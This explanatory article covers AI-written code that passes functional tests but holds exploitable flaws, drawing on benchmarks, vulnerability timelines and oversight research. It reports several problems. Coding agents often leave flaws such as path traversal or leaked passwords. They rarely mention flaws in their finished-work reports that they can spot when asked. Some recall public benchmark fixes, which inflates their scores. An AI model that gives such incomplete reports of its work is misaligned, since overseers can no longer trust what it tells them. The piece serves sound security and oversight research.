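# Overseeing AI outputs whose flaws appear only later under adversarial pressure

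## What is a flaw that only an adversary brings out?

Some of what AI systems produce works correctly in ordinary use and fails only when somebody deliberately looks for a way to make it fail. Suppose a user asks a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision) to build a document importer, a program that unpacks archives, such as ZIP files, into a folder. The user tries it on a few archives, finds every document where it should be, and starts using it. Months later a stranger sends an archive in which one file's name points to a place outside the folder, and the importer writes the file there. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses an importer of this kind to illustrate what checking functionality cannot catch.

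The damage depends on which file the archive replaces. Android Developers' *Zip Path Traversal*, part of Google's guidance for app developers, explains that an attacker can overwrite arbitrary files and, under some conditions, run code. It also warns that many archive libraries share the flaw. Human programmers make the mistake too, even when they know about it. Security NEXT's *「Docker Desktop」などに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report from August, describes a case in an archive library used by Docker, a popular set of tools for packaging and running software. The library checked each path as text, but the operating system could resolve that text to a different place. A reviewer who asked only whether the code contained a check would have missed the flaw.

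Contracts can have the same kind of defect. A clause may work for years until one party, looking for a way out of a payment, finds a reading the drafters never considered. A cipher may likewise encrypt and decrypt every message correctly before a mathematician finds a shortcut to the key.

### Outputs, overseers and checks

An *output* is anything an AI system delivers for use, such as code, a contract or a technical design. The *overseer* is the person, organisation or other AI system that decides whether to accept it, and the *acceptance check* is the test, review or rating the overseer uses to decide whether to approve or reward it. A *latent flaw* is a defect that the output already has when the overseer checks it and that ordinary use does not reveal. An *adversary* is anyone who searches for an input, reading or situation that makes the output fail in a way that benefits them. This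 includes people who may be acting entirely within the law, such as a company's lawyer who searches an old agreement for a way out.

Wu and colleagues' benchmark gives concrete examples of flaws that only an attack reveals. Each of its 150 scenarios starts from a real vulnerability and has two sets of tests. *Functional tests* check that code does what the user asked. *Security tests* check that it resists a known attack, here by replaying the attack against the running program. The team required the functional tests to pass on both the vulnerable and the repaired code, and the security tests to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the repaired code. Someone who runs only the functional tests therefore can't tell the two versions apart. Security tests alone aren't enough either, because a program that does nothing passes them all. Wu and colleagues note that people who build software by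 describing it to an agent mostly check whether it works and rarely read the code. Even the best agent in the team's trials produced code that passed both sets on only about a quarter of the tasks.

The same gap affects training. Developers *train* many models *on ratings or test results*, which means that a person or a program scores each output and the training procedure makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. If functional tests supply the score, the vulnerable importer and the repaired one receive the same reward, so training doesn't favour the repaired one. If the repaired version occasionally rejected a harmless archive and the tests included such an archive, it would receive a lower reward. Developers may eventually learn of the flaw, but only after a *feedback delay* (the time, or the number of further decisions, between producing an output and learning whether it had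 a flaw), and the model keeps writing importers in the meantime.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help a weaker or busier overseer judge the work of a more capable AI system. Latent flaws are difficult for these methods to handle. An overseer who cannot follow the work in detail can often still judge it by its results. For example, an accounting program that adds wrongly will eventually produce a total that somebody questions. But the vulnerable importer produces good results until somebody attacks it. To find the flaw before then, the overseer has to think of the attack or get help from a person or system that can.

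The importer's flaw is accidental, and accidental flaws are the main concern here. A person or an AI system can also plant a flaw on purpose, and then someone may already know how to exploit it when the overseer accepts the output.

### Random failure and adversarial failure

Suppose that one input in a billion triggers a flaw, and that a tester draws a million inputs at random. The chance that at least one of them triggers it is

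$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.001,$$

or about 0.1%. Even odds of hitting it would take roughly 690 million tests. An attacker who can work out the trigger, from the code or from experience of how such programs go wrong, needs one attempt.

The attacker's advantage in this example comes entirely from choosing the input. An attacker who guessed at random would do no better than the tester and would need a billion tries on average. A defender who reasons like an attacker gains the same advantage, which is why owners use red teams and bug bounties. A *red team* is a group of people or AI systems that the owners authorise to attack an output so that the owners learn of its flaws first. A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report valid flaws. The *residual risk* is the chance of harm from any flaws that remain after testing.

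A flaw that one input in a billion triggers is a fairly easy case, because a service that handles a billion inputs a day would run into it about once a day, and somebody might notice. The importer's flaw is harder to catch, because ordinary archiving software does not normally produce file names that point outside the folder. Ordinary archives almost never trigger the flaw, so years of trouble-free use are almost no evidence of how the importer would handle an archive from an attacker.

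An adversary also changes how to estimate the harm. For random failures, an engineer can multiply the chance of failure per use by the size of the loss, and a small enough chance makes even a large loss tolerable. That chance stops mattering once somebody is looking for the trigger. The risk then depends on whether the likely gain justifies the search and whether the search succeeds. An attacker who finds the trigger can use it on every installation that runs the same code, and can choose when to do so.

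The best-known version of this distinction is in Anderson and Needham's mid-1990s paper *Programming Satan's Computer*. In their terms, most engineers program Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by bad luck, while designers of security systems program Satan's computer, which gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". In the foreword to *Security Engineering*, Schneier likewise distinguishes random faults from an intelligent opponent who tries again and again.

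Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to keep working while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card. The encryption was sound, but nothing linked the PIN to the account number beside it. Honest customers could use their cards for years without any sign of trouble, and a scratch on the magnetic strip would almost never turn one valid account number into another. Thieves changed the account number on purpose and withdrew money from other people's accounts. The fraud led to at least two criminal trials before the bank moved to fully online processing.

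Small size did not protect the designs that Anderson and Needham examined. They were writing about protocols, the fixed exchanges by which computers prove their identity to each other, which typically involve two to five messages. Two published protocols of this kind contained serious errors that went unnoticed for twelve and seventeen years. (Needham was a co-author of the one that lasted seventeen.)

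### What "in time" means

Five events make up the history of a latent flaw: the overseer accepts the output, a defender discovers the flaw, an attacker discovers it, somebody writes a fix, and users install the fix. Acceptance comes at the start. Normally a defender has to discover the flaw before anyone can write a fix, and users cannot install a fix that nobody has written. The attacker's discovery is under no such constraint. It can come at any point after acceptance, and the harm depends largely on where the first attack falls in the chain of repair:

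- If users have already installed the fix, the attack fails. This is what "in time" means: users install the fix before anybody uses the flaw.
- If a fix exists but some users have not installed it, those users are exposed to an attack that they could have prevented.
- If defenders know of the flaw but have no fix, they can warn people or switch the importer off, at the cost of doing without it.
- If no defender knows, nobody has any particular reason to take precautions, and the attack itself may be the way the flaw comes to light.

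*On the Desirability of Possible Histories*, a paper from CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes it as a complete failure of the repair process when attacks begin before the vendor knows about the flaw. An attacker who discovers a flaw has not yet caused harm and may save it for later. But the discovery opens the *exposure window*, the time during which an attacker could use the flaw, which closes only when the fix is installed.

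WinRAR, a widely used program for opening archives, had the same kind of flaw as the importer, and its timeline shows how one flaw can be caught in time for one user and too late for another. On 18 July 2025 the security company ESET saw attackers using the flaw, before the developer knew it existed. ESET contacted the developer on 24 July. The developer fixed the flaw and published a test version that same day, then published the regular release on 30 July. Writing the fix took less than one of the twelve days between ESET's discovery and the regular release. A second group of attackers began using the flaw a few days after the first. The Russian company BI.ZONE also found the flaw independently, which is called *rediscovery*.

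ESET's monitoring data showed no successful compromise among the targets of the July campaign. But nearly a year later, two Russian state-linked groups were using the WinRAR flaw against Ukrainian government and military targets, according to research by the security firm Trend Micro reported in *Two Russian APT groups are exploiting a WinRAR flaw* (Constantin, 2026). Offices that updated WinRAR in August 2025 got the fix in time unless they had already opened a malicious archive, but those that never updated were still exposed in June 2026.

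CERT/CC has worked out how demanding the "in time" standard is. Its model has six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users deploy the fix, the public learns of the flaw, somebody publishes a working attack, and attacks begin. Some events can't precede others, which leaves 70 possible orders. In the best of them, the three steps of repair come before everything else, and in the worst, attacks come first and deployment last. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* assumes that, at each step, every event that could come next is equally likely. Under that assumption, the vendor would know of the flaw before attacks began in 75% of cases, a fix would be ready in 37.5%, and users would have deployed it in 18.7%. CERT/CC proposes these figures as a baseline for luck against which to judge skill, not as estimates of how often defenders succeed in practice. Finding a flaw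 first is far from enough to make users safe, because the fix must also be ready and deployed before attacks begin.

The model has two simplifications that matter here. It represents the order of events but not the time between them, and it treats deployment as a single event. In practice, as CERT/CC acknowledges, a fix reaches many installations on different dates, and WinRAR is a good example.

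The events are also not independent of one another, because attackers read the same announcements as everyone else. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which studies a programme that let selected firms use a restricted Anthropic model to find software flaws, cites earlier research showing that disclosing a flaw and releasing a patch each made attacks more frequent in the short run. Many users install patches slowly, so publishing a fix protects some people but temporarily puts others at greater risk.

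Announcing a flaw before users can install a fix is worse still. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) traced 593 flaws in Maven, a large public collection of Java software packages. Each flaw had a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. For 106 of them (18%), the fixed version was released only after the flaw had appeared in the US government's vulnerability database. In 66 of those cases, the corrected code already existed by then, but its maintainers had not yet released it.

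The usual terms for vulnerabilities do not quite capture this kind of flaw. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated methods for repairing vulnerabilities, calls a flaw a *zero-day* until the vendor releases a patch and an *N-day* afterwards. An N-day can therefore be just as dangerous as a zero-day to somebody who has not installed the patch. A one-off importer that an agent wrote for a single company has no vendor in this sense, so repair may never begin unless somebody at the company looks for flaws.

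It is also hard to establish from outside whether a fix came in time. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) gathered public records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. Only 15.7% had a dated record of a fix. Most of the exploitation dates were the days on which a catalogue listed the flaw, and real attacks may have begun well before then. After excluding bulk listings and pairs of dates they could not put in order, they found 59 vulnerabilities where the evidence of a fix came after the evidence of exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days. That gap mostly runs from a catalogue listing to a software distributor's package, so the true exposure could be longer or shorter. Settling the question would require knowing when each organisation installed the fix, which is not in the public record.

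## How often does AI-written code pass its tests and still have exploitable flaws?

In the benchmarks that check for it, most AI-written code that passes its tests has exploitable flaws. The Last Secure Code Benchmark (LSCBench), published in October 2026 and the source of the importer example above, tested six AI agents on 450 programming tasks. The best agent wrote working code for 91% of the tasks, but 72% of that code failed the security tests. Every task comes from a place where a real program once had a vulnerability, so the 72% figure is not the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable.

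### How LSCBench sets its tasks

Wu and colleagues took 115 of their 150 vulnerabilities from public CVE records, and five security experts reconstructed the other 35 from flaws in Java applications at their own companies. The 150 vulnerabilities cover seven programming languages and 24 kinds of weakness. The team scored each public case by how many files and lines the fix touched and by the size of the project, and favoured the hardest.

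Each vulnerability became three tasks of different sizes:

- **Function:** the team removed only the function or functions that had contained the flaw (a median of 94 lines) and asked the agent to fill the gap.
- **File:** it removed every file that the fix had touched (a median of 480 lines).
- **Repository:** it removed all the source code of a small project (under 8,000 lines), or part of a larger one, including the files that the fix had touched, and asked the agent to rebuild what was missing (a median of 2,480 lines).

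The specifications required the most care because a poorly worded sentence could reveal the fix or force the agent to use the vulnerable design. One AI system wrote them with access to the vulnerable code but not the fix. A second system, which had access to the fix, rewrote any clause that only the vulnerable version or only the fixed version satisfied. The five experts then checked every clause. The final specifications describe what the code must do without mentioning security.

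In one task, for example, six agents had to write a service that runs the operating system's command for attaching a disk. The specification gives the command but not how the program should launch it. Four agents launched it in a way that treats stored text purely as data. The other two built a line of text for the system to interpret, which lets an attacker add commands. All six versions passed the functional tests.

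The team also had to write its own attack tests, because many of the existing security tests only searched the source code for certain words, and a programmer could pass them by adding a comment. As a control, the team pasted the lines of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required that code to fail the security tests. Scenarios average about 11 functional tests and 7 security tests. The agents saw neither set, had no internet access and got one attempt at each task.

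### What the agents got right and wrong

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure at all three sizes | Works and is secure, with a security reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
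| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% | not tested |

The first two columns and the last give shares of the 450 tasks, and the third gives shares of the 150 scenarios. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional score and the lowest security score of the six models, so an overseer who chose by functional score alone would have picked the least secure one.

Avoiding a flaw once was weak evidence that a model would avoid it again. Claude Fable 5 secured 57 of the 150 scenarios at one or more of the three sizes, but only 18 of the 150 (12%) at all three. The models also succeeded on different tasks. 44% of the tasks were secured by at least one of the six models, though nobody could have known in advance which model to choose for each.

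Larger tasks were harder to complete but not clearly harder to secure. Every model had a lower functional pass rate on the repository tasks than on the function tasks. The rate of passing both sets of tests rose for three models and fell for three, although Wu and colleagues describe it as flat or rising for every model. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate rose from 20.0% to 30.7%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's had the largest fall, from 22.7% to 16.0%. Much of DeepSeek's fall seems to come from code that no longer worked, since the secure share rose slightly on the scenarios it completed at all three sizes. The team suggests that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the surrounding design, including its flaw, while an agent that writes a whole module can choose a different design.

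Working longer did not help much either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns (steps such as reading a file or running a command) and secured the most tasks, while three other models took about twice as many turns and secured fewer tasks. This comparison of six models is limited evidence by itself because they differ in many other ways. But within each model, secure solutions also took about as many turns as vulnerable ones, except for two models on the largest tasks.

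One of Kimi-K3's attempts illustrates why extra testing may not help. Asked to write code that imports settings from an uploaded archive, Kimi-K3 also wrote 33 checks of its own, none of which used a malicious file. Running them helped it find and fix a mistake in how the code handled corrupt archives. The code then passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the uploaded files with a library's default settings, which let an attacker use a file to make the server create objects of their choosing.

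The share of attempts that produced working, secure code varied widely with the kind of weakness. Across all six models, it was 34% for memory-safety tasks, where a flaw lets a program read or write outside the memory it should be using, and 23% for path traversal, the importer's flaw. It was 2.4% for server-side request forgery, where an attacker gets a server to fetch something on their behalf, and 0.7% for the exposure of private information. The last two groups contain only seven and eight scenarios, so their exact rates are uncertain, but every model did badly on both.

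Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to where the defence comes from. A programmer who writes a loop carefully will often check whether the list is empty, and that check may be all the security the loop needs. Deciding which data to withhold, however, requires a policy that the specification does not state. In one task, the agents had to restore the part of a program's configuration that holds a password. All six wrote code that printed the password with the other settings, as the surrounding code did for similar fields. Claude Fable 5 confirmed that the new section appeared in the program's reports and treated that as correct.

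The specification was arguably at fault here, because it said that this section of the configuration appears in the program's output and never said to exclude the password. But the benchmark is meant to represent users who leave out such instructions, and the password leaks regardless of who is to blame. An overseer who thinks of this risk can reduce it by stating that passwords must not appear in the output.

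### SusVibes and SecureVibeBench

Two earlier benchmarks used different tasks and found the same gap. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests for 100 Python projects. For each task, the team found a past security fix, went back to the version before it, deleted the affected feature and asked an agent to write it again. As security tests, the team used the tests that the project's maintainers had added with the fix. They revised those that only one particular implementation could pass, so that other equally safe solutions would pass too.

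The agent that wrote the most working code, Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework, completed 57.0% of the tasks. Its code was both working and secure on only 11.8% of the tasks, so 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable. In one case it rewrote the function that checks passwords in Django, a framework for building websites. The function accepted correct passwords and rejected wrong ones, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password. An attacker could use the difference in response time to work out which usernames existed.

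SecureVibeBench puts the agent in the position of the programmer who introduced the original security flaw. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the first version, *SecureAgentBench*, by tracing flaws in C and C++ projects to the change that had introduced them. They then reset each project to the version just before that change and asked agents to make the change themselves. To confirm that they had the right change, they checked that a known attack failed before it, succeeded after it, and failed again once the developers had fixed the flaw. This procedure cut almost 5,000 candidates to 254, and further checks left 105 tasks.

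The best agent in that version produced working and secure code on 15.2% of the tasks. The team's revised conference version, *SecureVibeBench* (2026), added newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and the best score rose to 23.8%. The scoring is stricter than LSCBench's in one respect. Chen and colleagues not only replayed the old attack but also ran a *static analyser*, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, and they did not count a solution as secure if it triggered a new warning. Static analysers raise false alarms, so some of the rejected code was probably sound.

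The two benchmarks agree fairly well if the warnings are set aside. The old attack succeeded on 46% of the working code in the 2025 version, where nearly all the flaws concern memory. On LSCBench's memory-safety tasks, 56% of the working code failed the security tests.

### Are newer models better?

Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, has kept running new models on SusVibes. It has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code is insecure, so its results are more useful for comparing models than for judging the absolute level of risk. Its *AI Code Security Benchmark* lists results for several models in the same framework, Claude Code. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code on 45.3% of the tasks and code that was also secure on 6.1%. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working code on 78.2% and code that was also secure on 10.6%. About 86% of each model's working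 code was vulnerable.

That share has since fallen. According to Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote working code on 87.2% of the tasks in September and secure code on 37.4%, so 57% of its working code was vulnerable. Its security score was almost twice that of Fable 5, the version tested in LSCBench, so LSCBench's best result may already understate what current models can do.

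However, some of the improvement on SusVibes may come from memory, because the fixes are public and models may have seen them in training. Endor Labs recorded strong scores for several new models, then found that some agents had recalled the original fix or found traces of it in the files they were given (Compagna, 2026, *Recall, not reasoning*). After the company corrected for this, the models still scored much lower on security than on functionality.

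Remembering existing code can also lower a model's score. LSCBench's experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had often reproduced a project's original code, including its vulnerability.

### Does it help to ask for secure code?

Wu and colleagues reran four of their models with one added sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose by 15 to 22 percentage points for three of the models, with almost no loss of functionality. GPT-5.6-Sol gained the most, going from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely improved. Such large gains from one sentence suggest that the models can often avoid a flaw but don't unless asked. Even with this request, more than half of each model's solutions still failed at least one set of tests. The request also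 did little for information exposure or server-side request forgery, perhaps because it doesn't specify what the policy should be.

Earlier experiments were less encouraging. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added a reminder for their best agent. It still solved 16 tasks securely, but more of its attempts ended without usable code. *RealSec-bench* (2026) likewise found that general security guidelines did not reliably prevent vulnerabilities and often led to code that would not compile.

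SusVibes tested more specific hints. Its main results, including the 11.8%, are for agents that had already received a general reminder. Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger versions with the same agent. In the first, the agent had to choose the likely weaknesses from a list before it wrote any code. Its secure solutions rose to 14.5%, but its working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. It chose about seven weaknesses per task, although most tasks had only one, and still often missed the right one. In the second, they told the agent which kind of weakness to avoid. Secure solutions reached only 15.1%, so recognising the danger was not this model's main obstacle.

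The older and newer results most likely differ because newer models can make better use of a reminder. But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and wording, and nobody has tested the same reminder on old and new models under the same conditions. A reminder takes almost no effort to add and seems well worth including with current models, though it does not replace a security test.

### Do agents copy flaws from the code around them?

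LSCBench's results by task size suggested that existing code might lead an agent to choose a vulnerable design. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in November in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They gave agents the same task several times, changing only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project.

Their first experiment had 96 tasks, each asking for a new web application in a folder that already held up to five others. The new application did not depend on its neighbours, and the instructions did not mention them. The team made a secure and an insecure version of every neighbour, and also ran each task with no neighbours. Insecure neighbours reduced the share of applications that both worked and were secure by 3.4 percentage points on average across three models. Secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points, a gap of 7.8 points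 between the two conditions.

The effect was much larger in the second experiment, where the agents had to fill in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project. The team chose 20 places where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred and the project had similar code elsewhere. For each place, it prepared two versions of the project, the original and an edited one, with the similar code mostly secure in one and mostly insecure in the other.

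All five models wrote less secure code in the insecure version, by 35.4 points on average. GPT-5.6-Sol's share of secure solutions fell from 91% to 42%. Sun and colleagues suggest the effect was larger here because the agents had to rely on the surrounding code to complete the task.

These percentages are not comparable with LSCBench's, because in the C and C++ tasks the team checked only that the project compiled and that one known attack failed, not whether the new code worked. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 20 tasks, from five projects. Without a neutral version, it is also unclear how much of the gap came from good examples and how much from bad ones. But the gap was in the same direction for every model in both experiments. In the web applications, the agents mainly copied the kind of flaw that applied to their own task, and neighbours with unrelated flaws made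 little difference.

When the team told agents to follow the project's existing style, a common request, GPT-5.6-Sol's gap in the C and C++ tasks grew from 49 to 55 points. A warning not to copy bugs, or a general security reminder, narrowed the gap for every model, but only to between 11 and 32 points. In the web applications, the warning also made agents less likely to copy good practices, so it seems to have reduced their reliance on existing code in general.

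The agents often had the knowledge they needed to avoid the flaw. When Sun and colleagues showed three of the models their own vulnerable solutions and asked whether the code contained any bugs, the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. But in their original reports on the finished work, the five models had mentioned it in 0% to 12% of cases. The team asked only about vulnerable solutions, so the result does not show how often a model would report a bug in sound code.

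When Sun and colleagues asked the models why they had written the code that way, the models said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the project. A model's explanation after the fact may not be the real cause, but here it fits the experiment's results. Sun and colleagues also raise the possibility that later agents may copy such code if developers accept it, but they studied only a single step.

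### From benchmark scores to ordinary code

The benchmarks overstate how often ordinary code is vulnerable, because they include only tasks that had already led somebody into a mistake. A little probability shows how strong this effect can be. Let $p$ be the chance that a programmer's first attempt at a task is vulnerable, which varies from task to task. Over all tasks, the average rate is $E[p]$. Now keep only the tasks on which one programmer wrote a vulnerable solution. Dangerous tasks are more likely to survive this selection, and a second programmer of equal skill who attempts them will write vulnerable code at the rate

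$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]},$$

which is never lower than $E[p]$ and can be much higher. If the chance is 2% on nine tasks out of ten and 50% on the tenth, the average rate is 6.8%. On the selected tasks it is about 37%. (These numbers are only an illustration.) LSCBench then selected again for difficulty, which may have widened the gap further. To estimate a rate for ordinary work, researchers have to sample AI-written code from real projects.

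The same selection rules out a simple comparison with people. LSCBench and SusVibes report no human score. SecureVibeBench uses the original developers' code as the standard for correct behaviour, but that code contains the flaw in every task, so the developers would score zero on security. Because the tasks were chosen for those failures, an agent that avoids the flaw in a quarter of them has not been shown to be better or worse than human programmers in general. A fair test would give the same specifications to programmers who had never seen the projects. Sun and colleagues' experiments avoid part of this difficulty by comparing each agent with itself, but they don't show whether people copy flaws from surrounding code as often as agents do.

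On these tasks, the scores probably make the code look safer than it is. A program that fails a security test has a real flaw, but one that passes may still have flaws the tests don't cover. SusVibes averages 3.5 security tests per task, and SecureVibeBench replays one known attack. Chen and colleagues' static analyser flagged possible new flaws in more than 20% of the working solutions, including some kinds not among the benchmark's original vulnerabilities. Some of those warnings will be false, but an adversary can look for flaws that were never in the benchmark.

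## How long do such flaws stay hidden?

Security flaws in large open-source projects have stayed in the code for about four years on average before anyone fixed them. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated lifetimes for 5,436 of 5,914 flaws with CVE entries, drawn from 11 projects written mainly in C or C++. Project averages ranged from about two years for Chromium, the browser code that Google Chrome uses, to almost nine for Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Flaws in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, lasted seven years on average. The code predates AI coding agents, so the figures describe human programmers' mistakes.

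### Tracing a fix back to the mistake

Version-control systems such as Git record every change to a project, called a *commit*, with its date. A flaw's lifetime runs from the commit that introduced it to the commit that fixed it. The fix is usually easier to find, because developers often put the CVE or bug number in its description. To find the origin, researchers run Git's "blame" command on the lines that the fix removed or altered. The command lists the commit that last changed each line, and researchers treat those commits as possible origins.

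The command can point to the wrong commit, because the last person to change a line may only have renamed something in it. Some fixes remove no code. A programmer might repair the document importer by adding a check on file names, for example. That leaves no faulty line to trace, so researchers have to trace the lines on either side of the check. A single CVE can also cover several mistakes. One CVE for the Linux kernel's Bluetooth drivers goes back to five commits over eight years. In such cases, Alexopoulos and colleagues count from the earliest mistake to the last fix.

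To find out how large the errors are, the team tested several methods on 1,171 flaws whose origins developers or researchers had already identified. An earlier method, which picks the most recent suspect and so gives a lower bound, made lifetimes 347 days too short on average. Another picks the suspect that the most lines point to. Its designers had reported 96% accuracy, but Alexopoulos and colleagues found that it named the right commit only about 40% of the time. Their own method doesn't try to pick one. It averages the suspects' dates:

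$$\hat d=\frac{\sum_i b_i d_i}{\sum_i b_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the date of suspect $i$ and $b_i$ is the number of times the command blames it. If six lines point to a commit from 2012 and two to a commit from 2016, the estimated date is 2013.

This method overestimated lifetimes by 117 days on average, and its errors on individual flaws had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so it is nearly useless for dating a single flaw. The errors mostly cancel over many flaws. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about 176 days either way, which is small enough to distinguish the average flaw lifetime in OpenSSL from that in Chromium.

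The lifetimes varied widely around the four-year average. Developers fixed a tenth of the flaws within 188 days and half within about three years, but a tenth lasted more than nine and a half years. The lifetimes roughly follow an *exponential distribution*, in which the chance of ending in the next year doesn't depend on age. Among flaws that developers eventually fixed, that chance was about 22%, whether the flaw was new or five years old. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence either that a flaw is about to surface or that it never will.

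A lifetime in this sense ends when developers commit the fix, not when users install it.

### Security flaws and ordinary bugs

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has a more direct record. By convention, a developer who fixes a kernel bug adds a tag naming the commit that introduced it. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 pairs of fixes and bug-introducing commits in January 2026. The bugs had lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years and a maximum of 20.7. The maximum is as long as the record, which starts in April 2005, when the kernel moved to Git, so the oldest bug may be older still.

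These are bugs of all kinds, and only 158 of the records have a CVE number. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that kernel flaws with a CVE number last 4.7 years on average, more than twice as long. Security flaws may last longer partly because they have no effect until somebody attacks, whereas users run into ordinary bugs and want them fixed. But developers also fix many security flaws before the next release without assigning a CVE, so the CVE-based figures leave out these short-lived flaws. The methods also differ, and only about 28% of the kernel's fixes carry the tag that Qu relied on.

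One of Qu's cases shows how a bug can last so long in heavily used code. In August 2006 a developer fixed a fault that made the kernel freeze while listing network connections. The fix introduced a new error. In one rare situation the kernel counted the same connection twice, so it never released the memory. The developer who fixed this error in August 2025 had to run one particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes to reproduce it.

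The two studies disagree about whether some kinds of flaws are harder to find. In Qu's data, race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of two operations, lasted 5.1 years on average, compared with 2.2 years for the misuse of empty pointers. Alexopoulos and colleagues saw differences between types when they pooled all their projects, but these were not statistically significant within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. They concluded that the pooled result came from projects having different mixes of flaws. Qu has far more data on the kernel, but sorted the bugs by keywords in the developers' descriptions.

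### Why recent code looks better than it is

These lifetimes cover only flaws that somebody found and fixed. They exclude flaws that nobody has found, and people have had the least time to find flaws in recent code.

Suppose programmers introduce 100 flaws in one year. Defenders find 40 of them in the first year and 20 in the second, and the other 40 stay hidden. A researcher who checks the records at that point sees only 60 flaws and reports that 67% were found within a year, when the true rate is 40%. If defenders find the remaining 40 over the next decade, the reported rate for that code will fall to 40%. A researcher who then compared it with two-year-old code would see an apparent improvement from 40% to 67%, although defenders had become no faster.

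More generally, let $F(t)$ be the share of flaws that defenders find within $t$ years. For code that is $T$ years old, the records show

$$\frac{F(1)}{F(T)}$$

instead of $F(1)$. With the exponential pattern above and an average of 4.1 years, the true one-year share is 22%. The records would show 24% for ten-year-old code, 35% for four-year-old code and 56% for two-year-old code.

Qu reports that the share of kernel bugs found within a year rose from 0% for bugs introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022. Qu treats this share as a fairer comparison because recent bugs cannot yet have long lifetimes. But the share has the same problem, because it counts only bugs found so far. If about 3,100 more bugs from 2022 are found, the figure will drop to 54%, the current figure for 2018. The 0% for 2010 is probably because developers were not yet using the tag, so their early fixes left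 no trace in the data. It is hard to believe that they found none of that year's bugs within twelve months. Kernel developers have better automated tests than they had in 2010 and may well be finding bugs faster, but these figures can't show by how much.

Statisticians usually handle unfinished cases with *survival analysis*. A medical researcher using it counts patients who are still alive at the end of a trial as having survived at least that long, rather than discarding them. But this requires knowing how many unfinished cases there are, and nobody can count undiscovered flaws.

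### AI-written code in real projects

Four studies from 2026 followed AI-written code after developers had accepted it into public projects. One points to lasting problems and the other three are fairly reassuring, but the four measured different things.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) identified 302,579 commits by five AI coding assistants and ran static analysers on the code before and after each one. The commits introduced 484,366 issues, and 22.7% of those the team could track were still in the latest version of the project. The share was about the same for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%). This may be because developers remove most issues either quickly or not at all, but the two age groups may also come from different tools and projects.

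Code smells, which are untidy patterns such as unused variables, made up 89.3% of the issues, and security issues only 4.7%. The most common security warning concerned unsafe file paths, the same class of weakness as the importer's. Liu and colleagues do not give a separate survival rate for security issues. It cannot be inferred from the overall rate, which would be less than five percentage points higher if every security issue survived than if none did. The study also does not compare AI commits with human ones. The AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed, but introduced and removed nearly equal numbers of code smells.

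These issues are also easier to find than most latent flaws, since any developer who runs the same analyser will see them. Even so, developers took a while to remove some of them. In one Microsoft project, GitHub Copilot wrote code that put a table name supplied by the user directly into a database command, which could let an attacker add their own commands. A maintainer replaced the code after several weeks.

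In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) asked whether developers soon have to rewrite the code that agents produce. They tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 accepted pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review) in 215 projects, following each line until somebody changed it or 2025 ended. Survival analysis works here because the researchers could count the lines nobody had touched. At any given time, an agent's line was 17% less likely to be changed next than a human's line in the same project. This result gives every pull request equal weight. If every line is weighted equally instead, a few huge pull requests dominate and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

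An unchanged line may be sound, or it may contain a flaw nobody has noticed. Rahman and colleagues recognise this and checked why developers made changes. Bug fixes accounted for 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed human code, a small difference. The researchers did not test either group's code for security flaws.

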